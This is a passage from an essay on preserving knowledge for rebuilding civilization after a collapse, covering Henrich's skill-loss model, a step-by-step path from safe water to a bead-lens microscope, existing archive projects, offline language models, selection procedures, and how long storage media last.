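The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that a population can become too small to keep its skills even if nobody dies suddenly. In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or insight, and the larger the population, the better its best learner is likely to be. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is:

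Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β is how much learners vary. Skill holds steady when the two parts cancel out, which happens when *N* equals e raised to the power of (α/β − 0.577). A slightly harder skill can therefore require a much larger population. The society needs 83 people if α is five times β, about 620 if it is seven times β, and about 4,550 if it is nine times β.

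Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found that bone tools became rarer and then disappeared several thousand years ago, and that people stopped eating scaly fish. Henrich concluded that there were too few Tasmanians to maintain the more difficult skills.

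Other researchers dispute both the history and the model. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that differences in hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the environment than on population size, and that the Tasmanians' tools may have suited their needs. Giving up fish could have been sensible if seals and shellfish provided more food for the same effort. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that people often learn from parents or neighbours instead of the best expert, and that evidence from traditional societies does not consistently link population size to complex technology. A 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues gave Henrich some support. Volunteers played a computer game in groups of 2 to 16, and larger groups were better at preserving a complicated fishing-net design. But the game lasted less than an hour, so it is weak evidence about what happens over thousands of years.

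If the model is even roughly right, it suggests that a good manual would reduce α by helping learners avoid some mistakes, a benefit Hanson's objection doesn't account for. If a manual reduced α from nine times β to seven times β, the population needed to maintain the skill would fall from about 4,550 to about 620. No one has measured how much a real manual reduces α, and the gain would be small for a skill that depends mainly on practice.

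### From clean water to a microscope

The route to Dartnell's microscope shows how much one simple-sounding invention can depend on others. Penguin Random House's *The Knowledge* makes the same point about radio, which takes both raw materials and a supply of electricity. Survivors who started from nothing would need roughly these steps:

| Step | Materials | Heat and tools | Hard to learn from a page | What survivors could salvage |
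|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe water | Water, fuel | Fire, pot | Very little | Pots, clear bottles |
| Soap | Fat, wood ash or soda | Fire, a pot that lye will not corrode | Judging the strength of the lye | Soap |
| Lime | Limestone or shells | Kiln at about 900°C | Telling when the stone is ready | Builders' lime, if still dry |
| Glass | Sand, soda, lime | Furnace well above 1,000°C, clay crucible | Managing the heat, cooling slowly | Windows, bottles |
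| Lens | Thin glass rod | Small hot flame | Forming a clear, round bead | Camera and spectacle lenses |
| Microscope | Bead, two thin metal plates, pin | Punch, file | Lighting and focusing | School microscopes |

Making water safe comes first because it takes the fewest resources and protects people soonest. Survivors could keep water at a rolling boil for one minute, or three minutes high in the mountains. If fuel were short, they could leave fairly clear water in transparent bottles for six hours in strong sunshine, or two days under cloud. Neither method removes poisons such as arsenic, so a manual would also have to explain how to choose a water source.

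Soap and glass share some ingredients. Lye from wood ash makes soft soap, while soda strengthened with lime makes hard soap. People once got soda by burning seaweed and salt-loving plants. Soda also lets sand melt at a temperature a charcoal furnace can reach, and lime keeps the glass from slowly dissolving in water. A community that learned to produce soda and lime for soap would therefore be much closer to making glass, and it could also use the lime in mortar and on acid fields. Readers of a general encyclopedia could easily miss these connections, because it would describe soap, glass and mortar in separate articles.

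Dartnell made rough glass in a weekend from beach sand, seashells, chalk and soda ash. A lens takes much less glass than a window, and a simple microscope needs only one lens. To make the lens, the maker draws heated glass into a thread and holds the end in a flame until it forms a bead. The bead's focal length is about three quarters of its diameter, and its magnification is 250 millimetres divided by the focal length. A one-millimetre bead magnifies about 330 times, enough to make a bacterium two thousandths of a millimetre long look about two thirds of a millimetre long. The maker fixes the bead in a hole between two metal plates, mounts the sample on a pin just behind the bead, and looks through the bead towards the light.

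Survivors with a broken bottle could get glass without soda, lime or a furnace. Glassmaking instructions would become valuable only once usable scrap was scarce, which might take centuries. A planner writing for the first generation should put the bead lens near the front and glassmaking much later.

The microscope would save fewer lives directly than the water and soap. It cannot show viruses, and a beginner could not use it to tell harmful bacteria from harmless ones. It could help convince people who doubted the hygiene rules, especially alongside an experiment with boiled broth. Broth in open jars usually turns cloudy within days, while broth boiled in jars with tight lids usually stays clear for longer. Some bacterial spores survive boiling, so the instructions should call for several jars and explain why a sealed one might still turn cloudy, or an honest experimenter could wrongly reject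 germ theory.

### A rule for choosing what to include

These examples suggest four tests for a piece of knowledge:

1. It is useful to a small population.
2. It makes other steps possible.
3. People can use it from text and pictures, without a teacher.
4. It is unlikely to survive anywhere else within reach.

The first test deals with Hanson's objection, and the third with tacit knowledge. An item that fails either test should usually wait, even if it is important today, because its readers couldn't use it.

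| Knowledge | Useful to few people? | Opens other steps? | Usable from a page? | Likely to be lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germs and sanitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for several generations |
| Producing lime and soda | From a few hundred people | Yes | Mostly | Fairly likely |
| Windmill with a generator | From a few thousand | Yes | Mostly | Fairly likely |
| Major surgery | Yes | Few | No | The skill, though not the textbooks |
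| Making solar cells | No | Some | No | Yes |
| Unpublished factory procedures | Seldom | Some | Partly | Yes |

The first and fourth tests are hard to pass together. Knowledge that a village can use tends to be common, since millions of subsistence farmers already have it and thousands of libraries describe it, while rare knowledge tends to be useful only to large industries. Very few individual facts would pass all four tests in the first decades after a collapse. Knowledge of sanitation might pass them after a thousand years, when most of the books were gone and nobody remembered the reasons for it.

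Existing libraries mainly lack a good order for learning what they contain. Dartnell complains that they describe how people do things now, which doesn't help a reader who would need to take a hundred smaller steps first. He wants a guide that builds each step on earlier ones and has several starting points, depending on how much survivors have lost. Such a guide could pass the fourth test even if every fact in it were already in a library, because the sequence would be new.

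Much of the material already exists. For *The Knowledge*, Dartnell downloaded about 10 gigabytes of documents from the appropriate technology movement, which designs equipment that people can build and repair locally. He found about 80 per cent of it useless for the purpose, but called 5 per cent, or around 500 megabytes, "absolute gold dust". One group in the same tradition designed an incubator for premature babies from common car parts, so that any mechanic could repair it. A planner could reasonably start by finding the best few hundred designs of this kind and working out what each one needs.

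### Collections that people have started

Dartnell's book is the best-known attempt at an ordered guide, but it is only about 300 pages long and was meant for people browsing in a bookshop. Dartnell admits to making some steps look easier than they are. Mathematics gets a single footnote because explaining it would have taken too many equations and diagrams. Dartnell would still take the book into a bunker, but describes it as a tiny sliver of what survivors would need.

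The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, is trying to build a larger, text-based collection. *InfoPreserver* (Smith) says it will include a "Rebuild Ladder", which sounds close to the ordered guide that Dartnell wants. Smith has worked on the collection for about 20 years and recently gathered some 500 documents as a starting point. One open question is how to teach English to people who cannot read, using only text and images. Failing to solve this would matter little to the first survivors but could make the whole collection useless to their descendants.

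Smith suggests that having this knowledge could cut the main part of recovery from perhaps 200 years to 20, but shows no calculation. That tenfold speedup is far larger than Rodriguez's estimate that all the world's surviving books would make recovery at most twice as fast. Twenty years is also barely long enough to raise and train one generation, and documents can't make children grow up faster. InfoPreserver's structure is promising, but its claim about speed is not a basis for deciding how much to spend.

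Open Source Ecology, founded by Marcin Jakubowski, publishes designs for machines. Its Global Village Construction Set lists 50, including a tractor, a brick press, a wind turbine and an induction furnace. Dartnell likes the idea because each machine is supposed to help people build others. Volunteers have built working versions of some of them, which is more practical testing than most collections have had. But the brick press, one of the most developed, uses steel plate, hydraulic cylinders and an electronic controller. Survivors could build it as long as they had a scrapyard and a good welder, but otherwise a wooden mould for mud bricks would be a better design.

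Offline Wikipedia has the opposite strengths. Kiwix, a non-profit, packages the English edition with pictures in a file of roughly 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. No other collection covers so much at so little cost, and a survivor could look up an unfamiliar disease or mineral in seconds. But under its own rules, Wikipedia is not an instruction manual. An article about soap is more likely to explain the chemistry and history than how much ash a beginner should use. Dartnell calls it "an absolute mess of information". Kiwix also offers practical and medical collections, and a planner should include some of those too.

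None of these projects has shown that a community could rebuild an industry from its contents. The Future Fund, a charitable fund that closed in 2022, had hoped to support "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would recreate important technology using only the tools and knowledge survivors would have. Dartnell points out that a realistic drill would take thousands of people and perhaps several generations. Smaller trials could still test individual instructions. For example, a trial could give ten strangers each a bottle, a burner and the page about bead lenses. The page would need rewriting if only one of them made a usable microscope.

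### Language models that run offline

A language model can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection once somebody has downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a good laptop because it fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. That year the programmer Simon Willison told MIT Technology Review that such a model was like a "condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia" and could help reboot society from a USB stick.

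The main advantage of a model over a library is that the reader can ask it about a particular situation. A farmer could describe yellow leaves and sandy soil in Swahili and get a suggestion in Swahili, without knowing which English textbook to open. If the first batch of soap failed to set, the model could prompt for details of the fat and the ash and suggest a change. It could also arrange instructions to suit the tools a village had. A model that could speak might even teach people to read, the problem that InfoPreserver has not solved. It still could not feel how stiff the dough was or guide a learner's hands, so it would replace only part of what a good teacher does.

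Its errors are a serious weakness. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-20b without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for language models. The model answered 6.7 per cent correctly and 91.4 per cent wrongly, so it almost never declined to answer. A version about six times as large got 16.8 per cent right and 78.2 per cent wrong, but needed far more memory. Advice about common subjects such as soap would probably be wrong less often, because they appear many times in training data and the test concentrates on obscure facts. Open models have also improved quickly since 2025. But a small model still has less room for rare details than a large one, and an error in one detail about drug doses or edible mushrooms can kill someone.

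Without the internet, survivors could check the model's answers only against other material they had, so the model and a library are worth more together than either is alone. The software can search an offline collection first, give the model the relevant pages and show them beside its answer. Readers could then check, for example, whether a drug dose in the answer matches the one on the page. For dangerous tasks, they should follow the page and use the model only to find or translate it. Planners should test the model, library and search software together on the exact computer they intend to store, with people who do not already know the answers.

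Electricity would be a manageable problem at first. A laptop that draws 60 watts and takes two minutes to answer a question uses two watt-hours per answer. A 100-watt solar panel with four hours of full sun produces 400 watt-hours, enough for about 200 answers a day before losses in the battery and wiring. The panel would probably outlast the battery and the laptop. Survivors could salvage spare parts for a while, but they could not make new memory or processors until they had rebuilt one of the most complicated industries in the world. A model would therefore be useful for the first years or decades, but not a thousand years later. If AI had caused the catastrophe, some people might refuse to trust a model even while it worked.

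Survivors might best spend those years turning the model's answers into printed manuals. They could have it adapt a manual to the local language, crops and scrap, try the instructions, correct the mistakes by hand and print the version that worked. Planners can do much of this before any catastrophe, while experts are alive to catch the errors. A current model could sort through Dartnell's 10 gigabytes, propose which steps depend on which, and draft the missing pages. People would then have to test the instructions, for example by building and firing the kilns they describe.

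## How projects choose their contents and what they should leave out

Even with good tests for individual instructions, a planner still has to decide who applies them, how much room to allow, and what to do with knowledge that is both useful and dangerous. The Long Now Foundation used expert lists and votes to choose books for a library, and for the Rosetta Disk it collected the same few texts in as many languages as it could. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, copied almost everything that was in active use.

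### The Manual for Civilization

The Manual for Civilization is a library in The Interval, a venue that the Long Now Foundation opened in San Francisco in 2014. The foundation describes the collection as the roughly 3,500 books "most essential to sustain or rebuild civilization". It asked people which books they would want if they were stranded on an island or a "small hostile planetoid". The number of books is how many fit on the shelves, according to the foundation's *What books would you want to restart civilization from scratch?*, rather than an estimate of what survivors would need.

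The foundation first put the question to its board, staff, members and donors, and invited lists from guests such as the musician Brian Eno and the novelist Neal Stephenson. Supporters then voted online between pairs of books in the same category, and software turned their choices into a ranking. The foundation's leaders combined the votes with the guests' lists, and its director, Alexander Rose, made the final decisions. By about 2017 Rose had approved some 1,400 of more than 2,500 suggestions.

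Voters can choose between two books much more easily than they can rank thousands, but these votes rate each book on its own. If voters preferred each of ten gardening books to the only book on making lime, all ten could be chosen ahead of it, even though the tenth would add almost nothing to the other nine. Voters also tend to know famous books better than obscure ones. Somebody therefore has to check whether the winning books work together as a set.

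The collection has four categories, and only one, "Mechanics of Civilization", is mainly practical. It covers subjects such as growing food, midwifery and forging tools. The others are great works of literature and thought, science fiction, and books on long-term thinking. Heath Rezabek, a librarian who interned on the project, explained that the last two were included partly because they interest the foundation's community. One reader objected that science fiction "won't show a city slicker how to grow tomatoes". Rezabek called the San Francisco collection a "conversation starter" and said nobody was presenting it as a vault to rely on in an emergency.

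The foundation also says that it wants to prompt discussion about civilization's past and possible future. The contents suit that purpose well but are much less suited to the stated aim of rebuilding, so a planner should not copy the list just because of its title.

### The Rosetta Disk

The Long Now Foundation chose the medium for its Rosetta Disk before the contents. According to the Rosetta Project's *Rosetta Collection*, the foundation wanted to test a method of etching tiny pages onto nickel and looked for suitable content. It settled on a modern version of the Rosetta Stone, whose parallel texts let scholars decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs. The disk, finished in 2008, has more than 13,000 pages about more than 1,500 languages.

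The team tried to gather the same things for every language: a description of its speakers and where they live, its sounds, grammar and writing system, a list of basic words, and a text that also exists in the other languages. Doug Carlston, a board member, suggested the opening of Genesis because it had probably been translated into more languages than anything else. The Long Now Foundation says it expected the job to take a year. It took eight because no ready-made library of translations existed. Jim Mason, an artist and linguist, ran the project at first, and academic linguists joined later. Momméja (2024) points out in *Time, bits, and nickel* that a disk like this is finite and, unlike a web archive, can be expanded only by making another disk.

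An obvious objection to preserving languages is that they do little for recovery. Genesis in 1,500 languages would not help a parent treat a sick child. The Rosetta Project's *About* acknowledges that cures for diseases or blueprints for major technology would also have been appropriate, but says the foundation chose to begin with a "decoder ring" for anything else people might leave behind. The project's *Concept* suggests that the disk could one day help people rediscover "valuable society sustaining knowledge".

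That would require useful documents to survive in a language that nobody could read any more, and the finder would need to know another language on the disk. The first survivors of a collapse would still be able to read their own languages. Readers thousands of years later might need the disk, but it would give them only about nine pages per language. They would not learn the words for lye, furnace or valve from a list of 100 to 200 everyday words and a creation story. If the foundation had divided the same space among the ten languages with the most technical books, each would have had over 1,300 pages, enough for a large illustrated dictionary. That disk would be much more useful for reading an engineering library, but it would document far fewer languages.

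The disk is easier to justify as a cultural record. Linguists predict that between half and nine tenths of the world's languages will disappear within a century, many with little documentation. Even without a global catastrophe, the disk could preserve something that would otherwise be lost.

### The Arctic Code Vault

GitHub wants to preserve open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, for a thousand years. On 2 February 2020 it copied every public project that met at least one of three conditions, which GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* sets out:

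- someone had changed the code since 13 November 2019;
- someone had changed it in the past year, and at least one user had given it a star, which works like a bookmark;
- at least 250 users had given it a star, however old it was.

GitHub took only the latest version of each project. To save space, it left out larger files that were not plain text unless the project had at least 250 stars. GitHub (2020) deposited the resulting 21 terabytes of data, on 186 reels of film, in a disused coal mine on Svalbard in July 2020.

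GitHub's staff set the conditions and software applied them, so nobody judged whether a project was good. Owners could opt out. GitHub's *The Arctic Code Vault starts production* (2020) describes an advisory board that included experts in archaeology, linguistics and history. In GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*, one adviser, the historian Ada Palmer, gives a good reason for taking so much. She observes that many letters by Renaissance aristocrats survive, but historians would like to have ordinary people's shopping lists.

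Each reel begins with a guide that a person can read by eye. It explains in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish what software is, where each project is stored and how to recover it. Most of the code is compressed and stored as QR codes. According to PC Gamer's *GitHub has a copy of every open source project in its database*, the guide warns that decoding them without computers would be "very tedious and difficult". Two years after the first deposit, GitHub added the full text of Wikipedia in the same five languages and the Tech Tree, a mostly human-readable collection about computers and the technologies they depend on.

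The vault suits historians better than people trying to rebuild. GitHub's *Greatest Hits* says that only a relatively small number of the projects are likely to be of practical use. GitHub chose about 17,000 of these by how many stars they had and how many other projects relied on them, and gave copies to libraries in Oxford, Stanford and Alexandria. It added 5,000 projects chosen at random for future historians. If a tenth of all the projects shared some habit, the share in a random sample of that size would usually be within one percentage point of a tenth, so historians would need the full set mainly to study rare things.

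The code could be useful to a society that still had working computers but had lost its software, perhaps after an emergency shutdown of networks. A farming village without computers could not use it. Even the Tech Tree would become useful only late in a recovery, when people were close to making electronics again.

### Biases in the selection

Stars, votes and numbers of translations all measure popularity. GitHub's count of how many other projects rely on a piece of code is closer to what a planner needs, because hundreds of well-known programs can depend on one dull component. Making soap, glass and mortar similarly depends on lime. A planner could count how many other instructions in a collection depend on each one, and would probably find that nobody would nominate some of the most important ones.

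Prestige makes the problem worse. Times Higher Education's *The library* says that technology, agriculture and gardening have no well-maintained canon of great books. A curator can easily find lists of the best novels, but would struggle to find a list of the best drainage manuals.

Collections also favour the language and background of the people who make them. In 2010 Rose published a list of resources for restarting civilization and warned in a Long Now Foundation post that they were "extremely biased" towards English, the United States and Western culture. When Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the foundation, chose 76 books for the Manual, the writer Maria Popova counted one by a woman, one with a female co-author and one edited by a woman. The foundation then invited Popova to send a list. In The Marginalian's *33 Books on How to Live* (2014), Popova concluded that no short list could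 represent everybody, because every group contains smaller groups.

A more achievable goal for a recovery collection is that the likely survivors can read it. A huge number of people can read at least one of GitHub's five languages, but someone who reads only Swahili or Portuguese can't. Smaller collections are also easier to translate. Translating 500 pages of instructions into 20 languages would produce 10,000 pages, which a small organization could manage. Translating the whole Manual for Civilization into just one language would produce more than a million pages, assuming 300 pages a book.

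Money can also influence the choice. The Long Now Foundation drew many of its book suggestions from members and from donors to The Interval, and it offered some supporters a shelf of books dedicated to them. There is no sign that anyone bought a place for a particular book, but people who pay to join a society for long-term thinking are unlikely to know what a subsistence farmer would want to look up. Planners should ask farmers, midwives and mechanics directly, and pay them for their time.

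The hardest bias to correct is the one towards knowledge that someone has already written down. Kevin Kelly, another member of the foundation's board, recently asked the AI model Claude to choose 200 books for rebuilding civilization. In *The Forever Book*, he calls the result one of the best lists he has seen and says it included useful manuals he had never heard of. But he doubts that any list of books would be enough, because most industrial know-how is unwritten. Ezell and colleagues propose that curators seek out unwritten technical processes and cultural knowledge. This requires interviews and filming, so it needs its own share of the budget.

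### Preserving a culture or speeding recovery

Many disputes about contents are disputes about purpose. In The Technium's *The Library of Utility*, Kelly imagines a mountain library devoted entirely to recovery, with about 10,000 books on practical subjects and no literature, history or philosophy. Like the guide Dartnell wants, it would have several starting points, so a reader who could already make waterproof glue would go straight to plywood.

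The case for putting recovery first is that lives depend on it. People who are hungry or ill need help soon, while a society that recovers can write new songs and novels. Keeping more people alive also helps preserve culture, since culture needs people to enjoy it.

The argument for including culture is that it cannot be recovered once lost. Survivors could eventually rediscover soap, because the chemistry would be the same, but nobody could rediscover a forgotten language or a lost poem. Despite his austere mountain library, Kelly now writes that literature, philosophy and mathematics are part of what makes civilization "worth rebuilding". This argument is strongest for things with few copies. Shakespeare's plays are in so many homes and libraries that a backup would hardly change their chances of survival, whereas a recording of the last speakers of a language might exist on a single hard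 drive.

Some works serve both aims. Rose doubts that technical knowledge is the main thing survivors would lack, because an aqueduct is useless without a society to maintain it. A plain account of how villages have shared irrigation water without fighting over it might speed recovery more than another engineering book.

A planner should decide in advance how much space each aim gets and choose separately within each share, because it makes little sense to score a poem against a drainage manual. Text takes up so little digital storage that poems and manuals seldom compete for it. On paper or etched metal, every page costs money, so the planner has to make the choice openly.

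### What to leave out

Duplicates and bad instructions are the easiest things to omit. Old technical books are attractive because their copyrights have expired, but some of their advice can kill. According to Make: (2014), the Survivor Library, a collection of such books, carries a warning that many date from before people understood how diseases spread or how toxic mercury is. A warning at the front of a book is a weak safeguard, because a reader may open the book in the middle or find it with the first page missing. Correcting the dangerous passages or leaving them out would be better.

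Detailed knowledge of weapons and pathogens poses a different problem, because people might use it to cause harm. A commenter on *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals* argues that human-made catastrophes, which technology makes possible, are probably much more likely than natural ones. The commenter concludes that preserving an unbiased sample of today's knowledge could lead the next civilization into "the same kind of catastrophe again".

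Survivors would lose very little from such an omission. A village would not need a bomb design, and a society advanced enough to build a bomb could eventually work out the design itself. Omission would therefore only delay the danger, but the delay could still be valuable. Ezell and colleagues hope that a recovering society would practise "differential technological development", developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

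The material could also do harm before any collapse if people can read the archive today. The makers of a permanent archive cannot remove material later. GitHub's *FAQ* says the company is unable to remove anything already in the Arctic vault. Material that looks harmless now may turn out to be dangerous in 20 years, so a permanent archive needs stricter rules than a website.

The main reply is that nobody can check a bulk copy properly. Ezell and colleagues propose sending 84.5 million journal articles to the Moon. Reading them at one minute each would take about 700 years of full-time work. Software could do it much faster but would make mistakes. Suppose one article in 10,000 is dangerous, and the software catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would miss about 85 dangerous articles and discard about 845,000 harmless ones. It would also miss some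 hazards that arise only when a reader combines several harmless papers.

This is a good argument against promising that a bulk archive is safe, but a weak one for including everything. Excluding whole categories, such as weapons engineering and methods for making pathogens more dangerous, would remove much of the risk without anyone reading every page. Planners can also keep bulk copies in libraries that can correct or restrict them, and put only a small, fully reviewed collection on permanent media. Omitting something from one archive makes little difference if ordinary libraries survive, but it matters most if the archive outlasts everything else, which is the situation its builders have in mind.

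Leaving out whole subjects because they can be misused would remove knowledge that survivors need, such as how cholera spreads and how to treat it, or the chemistry of fertilizer, which overlaps with that of explosives. A backup can reasonably keep prevention, treatment, safe handling and general principles, and omit anything that mainly helps someone cause mass harm.

### A record of what went wrong

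Ezell and colleagues would also store an account of the catastrophe itself, including the mistakes that led to it, much as an aircraft's black box records a crash. Their lunar archive could do this because it would keep receiving data from Earth until the end. The builders of a sealed vault could describe only dangers and near misses they already knew about. For example, in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

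A very detailed account of a disaster could serve as instructions for causing another. The history of an engineered pandemic should cover who ignored which warnings, how the disease spread and what slowed it down, but not how the pathogen was made.

Warnings sometimes work across generations. After a tsunami in 1933, people in the Japanese village of Aneyoshi put up a stone with a warning not to build below it. Their descendants obeyed, and in 2011 the water stopped about 100 metres short of the stone. Elsewhere on the same coast, people built below similar stones. The Aneyoshi warning was much easier to follow than one like "Do not misuse science" would be, because it specified a single action and stood where that action mattered.

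### A selection procedure

1. **State the user.** Write one sentence saying who will use the collection, where and when. For example: "A town of 5,000 people in a temperate region, in the first 20 years after a collapse."
2. **Set a size limit.** Base it on what the users can store, search and read, and divide it between recovery and culture. The example town gets 1,000 pages for recovery.
3. **Score the items.** For recovery, rate each item on the four tests for useful knowledge, shown as columns in the table below. Multiply the ratings and divide by the number of pages. Two people should score separately and discuss any large differences.
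4. **Fill the gaps.** Read the winners as a set. If the lime instructions assume that the reader has a kiln, add the kiln. Check the languages, and commission pages on skills that nobody has written down.
5. **Review the hazards.** Ask specialists who did not choose the items to look for dangerous or outdated content. If they are unsure about something, keep it off permanent media.
6. **Publish the reasons.** List who chose, who paid, what the scores were and what nearly got in.

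The table applies the third step to the example town. Ratings run from 0 to 3, and a zero rules an item out. The rating for making other steps possible starts at 1, because an item such as a guide to childbirth is worth having even if it leads to nothing else.

| Item | Useful to 5,000 people | Opens other steps | Works without a teacher | Otherwise lacking | Pages | Score per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
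| Safe water and sanitation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 1.35 |
| Making lime and soda | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 0.9 |
| Childbirth | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Windmill with a generator | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Making solar cells | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 200 | 0 |

The ratings are judgements, and publishing them lets a midwife or a potter point out mistakes. Planners should withhold only part of the hazard review. They should name the categories they excluded and explain why, but they should not list the exact passages, because the list would help people find the hazardous material.

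## How long storage media last and what it takes to read them

The example town's 1,000 pages would fill about three thick books, and ordinary paper is good enough if the townspeople need them within 20 years. Planners need to choose the storage medium, the physical material that carries the information, more carefully for a larger collection or for readers many centuries from now. They have to weigh how long a medium lasts against how much it holds, what it costs, and what equipment people need to read it.

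In the table, "measured" means people have used or read examples of that age. "Extrapolated" means someone calculated the lifetime from tests that sped up decay in an oven, and "claimed" means the figure comes from a maker or promoter.

| Medium | Capacity | Lifetime | Basis | Cost of the medium | Needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | About 2 kilobytes a page | Over 1,100 years at best, under 100 for cheap acidic paper | Measured | A few cents a page | Eyes |
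| Fired clay | About a page per tablet | Over 4,000 years at best | Measured | Low | Eyes |
| Polyester film | About 113 gigabytes a reel | 500 to 1,000 years | Extrapolated | No standard price | A lens for pictures of pages; a scanner and computer for data |
| Etched nickel | About 13,000 pages a disc | 2,000 to 10,000 years | Claimed | No standard price | Microscope |
| Ceramic layer on glass | About 2 terabytes per A4 sheet, projected | Thousands of years | Claimed | No standard price | Powerful microscope, computer |
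| Hard disk | Up to 40 terabytes | 5 to 20 years | Measured | About $15 a terabyte | Computer |
| Magnetic tape | 30 or 40 terabytes a cartridge | 10 years; up to 30 | Measured; claimed | About $10 a terabyte | Matching drive, computer |
| Fused silica glass | 4.84 terabytes a plate | Over 10,000 years | Extrapolated | Not on sale | Polarized-light microscope, camera, computer |
| Borosilicate glass | 2.02 terabytes a plate | Over 10,000 years | Extrapolated | Not on sale | Phase-contrast microscope, camera, computer |
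| Synthetic DNA | 100 terabytes a capsule, announced | Centuries or millennia | Extrapolated | Far more than tape | DNA sequencer, chemicals, computer |

The measured lifetimes of paper and clay overstate how long a typical copy lasts, because they come from the copies that survived. The oldest dated printed book, a copy of the Buddhist *Diamond Sutra* from the year 868, lasted because somebody sealed it in a cave in the dry north-west of China. Damp and insects destroyed an unknown number of other books from that century. Some Mesopotamian clay tablets survived because a palace fire baked them hard. A planner who wants a typical copy to last as long as these has to store it somewhere similarly dry and sealed.

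Film and ceramic can hold either pages that people can read or denser data for machines. Pictures of pages on film can be read with only a lens, but the Arctic Code Vault fits about 113 gigabytes on each reel by storing most of its code as patterns that a scanner must read. Manufacturers have made polyester film only since the 1950s, so any estimate that it lasts for centuries comes from tests that heat the film in an oven to speed up aging.

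A potter can fire a tablet with a page of large letters on it. At the other extreme, the company Cerabyte and researchers at TU Wien in Vienna have made a ceramic QR code with dots about 49 nanometres wide. That is roughly a tenth of the wavelength of visible light, so people need an electron microscope to see the code. Sandle (2026), in *From nanoscale novelty to enterprise data strategy*, suggests that ceramic could make long-term storage less of a continuing burden and more of a one-time investment. This would suit a backup that nobody may be able to maintain, unless its first readers have no electricity to run a microscope.

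### Disk, tape and flash

Most large digital archives use hard disks and magnetic tape, and copy everything to new equipment every few years. In Microsoft's *Sealed in glass*, Ant Rowstron, an engineer working on a rival technology, says a disk might last five years and a tape ten, "if you're brave". HPE, which sells tape, quotes a life of up to 30 years under its recommended storage conditions. But the dominant tape format, LTO, came out in 2000 (Tadic 2026, *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements*), so nobody has yet kept an LTO cartridge for 30 years.

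A tape can also outlast the machines that read it. IBM warns that LTO-10 drives, the newest generation, cannot read LTO-9 or LTO-8 cartridges. A tape vault therefore needs its own drives, spare parts and a computer with the right software, all of which will age too.

The tape itself is cheap. Backupworks' *Tape Media* lists a 30-terabyte cartridge at $295, or about $10 a terabyte. In 2025 hard disks cost about $15 a terabyte and flash memory about $66, according to *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026). The world's books, estimated at 60 terabytes, would fit on two cartridges for $590. But a drive to read them costs more than $10,000, according to Tom's Hardware, so a small archive would spend nearly all its money on the drive.

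Flash memory, used in memory cards and USB sticks, is a poor choice for data that no one will maintain. Its cells gradually leak electrons (DSHR's Blog, *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, 2026), so someone has to read and rewrite the data regularly. An offline encyclopedia on a memory card is useful to carry but should not be the only copy in a sealed box.

Disk and tape are still useful in a backup. While industry is running, an institution can replace them on schedule. After a collapse, survivors would have roughly a decade to print what they needed, or longer if the equipment happened to keep working.

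### How an oven stands in for a thousand years

Nobody can wait 1,000 years for a test result, so engineers heat samples and measure how much faster they decay. Most of these tests rely on an equation that the chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed in 1889:

r = A × e^(−E/bT)

Here *r* is the rate of decay and *T* is the temperature in kelvins, which is degrees Celsius plus about 273. *E* is the activation energy, the energy barrier atoms must cross for the change to happen. *A* is a constant for the material, and *b* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin. Testers measure the rate at several oven temperatures and plot its logarithm against 1/*T*. If a single process causes the damage, the points lie on a straight line. The slope gives *E*, and extending the line gives the rate at room temperature.

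To compare two temperatures, *A* cancels out:

time at T₂ ÷ time at T₁ = e^((E/b) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁))

*Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* (Allison, Anderson and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) describes such a test for Project Silica, Microsoft's attempt to store data in glass. The researchers heated pieces of written borosilicate glass to between 440 and 500°C and watched the marks fade. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's Project Silica write-once storage could store terabytes of data*, they found an activation energy of 3.28 electronvolts, which makes *E/b* about 38,060.

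Suppose the marks fade by a certain amount in one hour at 500°C (773.15 kelvins). The values of 1/*T* at 500°C and 290°C (563.15 kelvins) differ by 0.0004823. Multiplying this difference by 38,060 gives 18.36, and e to the power of 18.36 is about 94 million. The same fading at 290°C would therefore take 94 million hours, or about 10,700 years.

| Temperature | Time for the same fading |
|---|---|
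| 500°C | 1 hour |
| 440°C | 63 hours |
| 290°C | 10,700 years |
| 20°C | About 10³¹ years |

The figure in the last row, which is longer than the universe's age of about 14 billion years, means that heat at room temperature will not erase the marks. Something else will destroy the plate first, so the figure does not predict how long a plate on a shelf will last.

Errors grow as the extrapolation gets longer. If the true activation energy were 5 per cent lower, the time at 290°C would fall to about 4,300 years and the time at 20°C would fall more than fiftyfold. The glass lasts so long that this hardly matters, but it would matter for film. If a maker tested film at 80°C and assumed an activation energy of 1 electronvolt when it was really 0.8, film predicted to last 1,000 years at 20°C would last about 260.

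The method also assumes that the same process does the damage in the oven and on the shelf. Reactions that need water don't occur in a dry oven, but they may be the ones that ruin paper in a damp cellar, so careful testers control humidity as well as heat.

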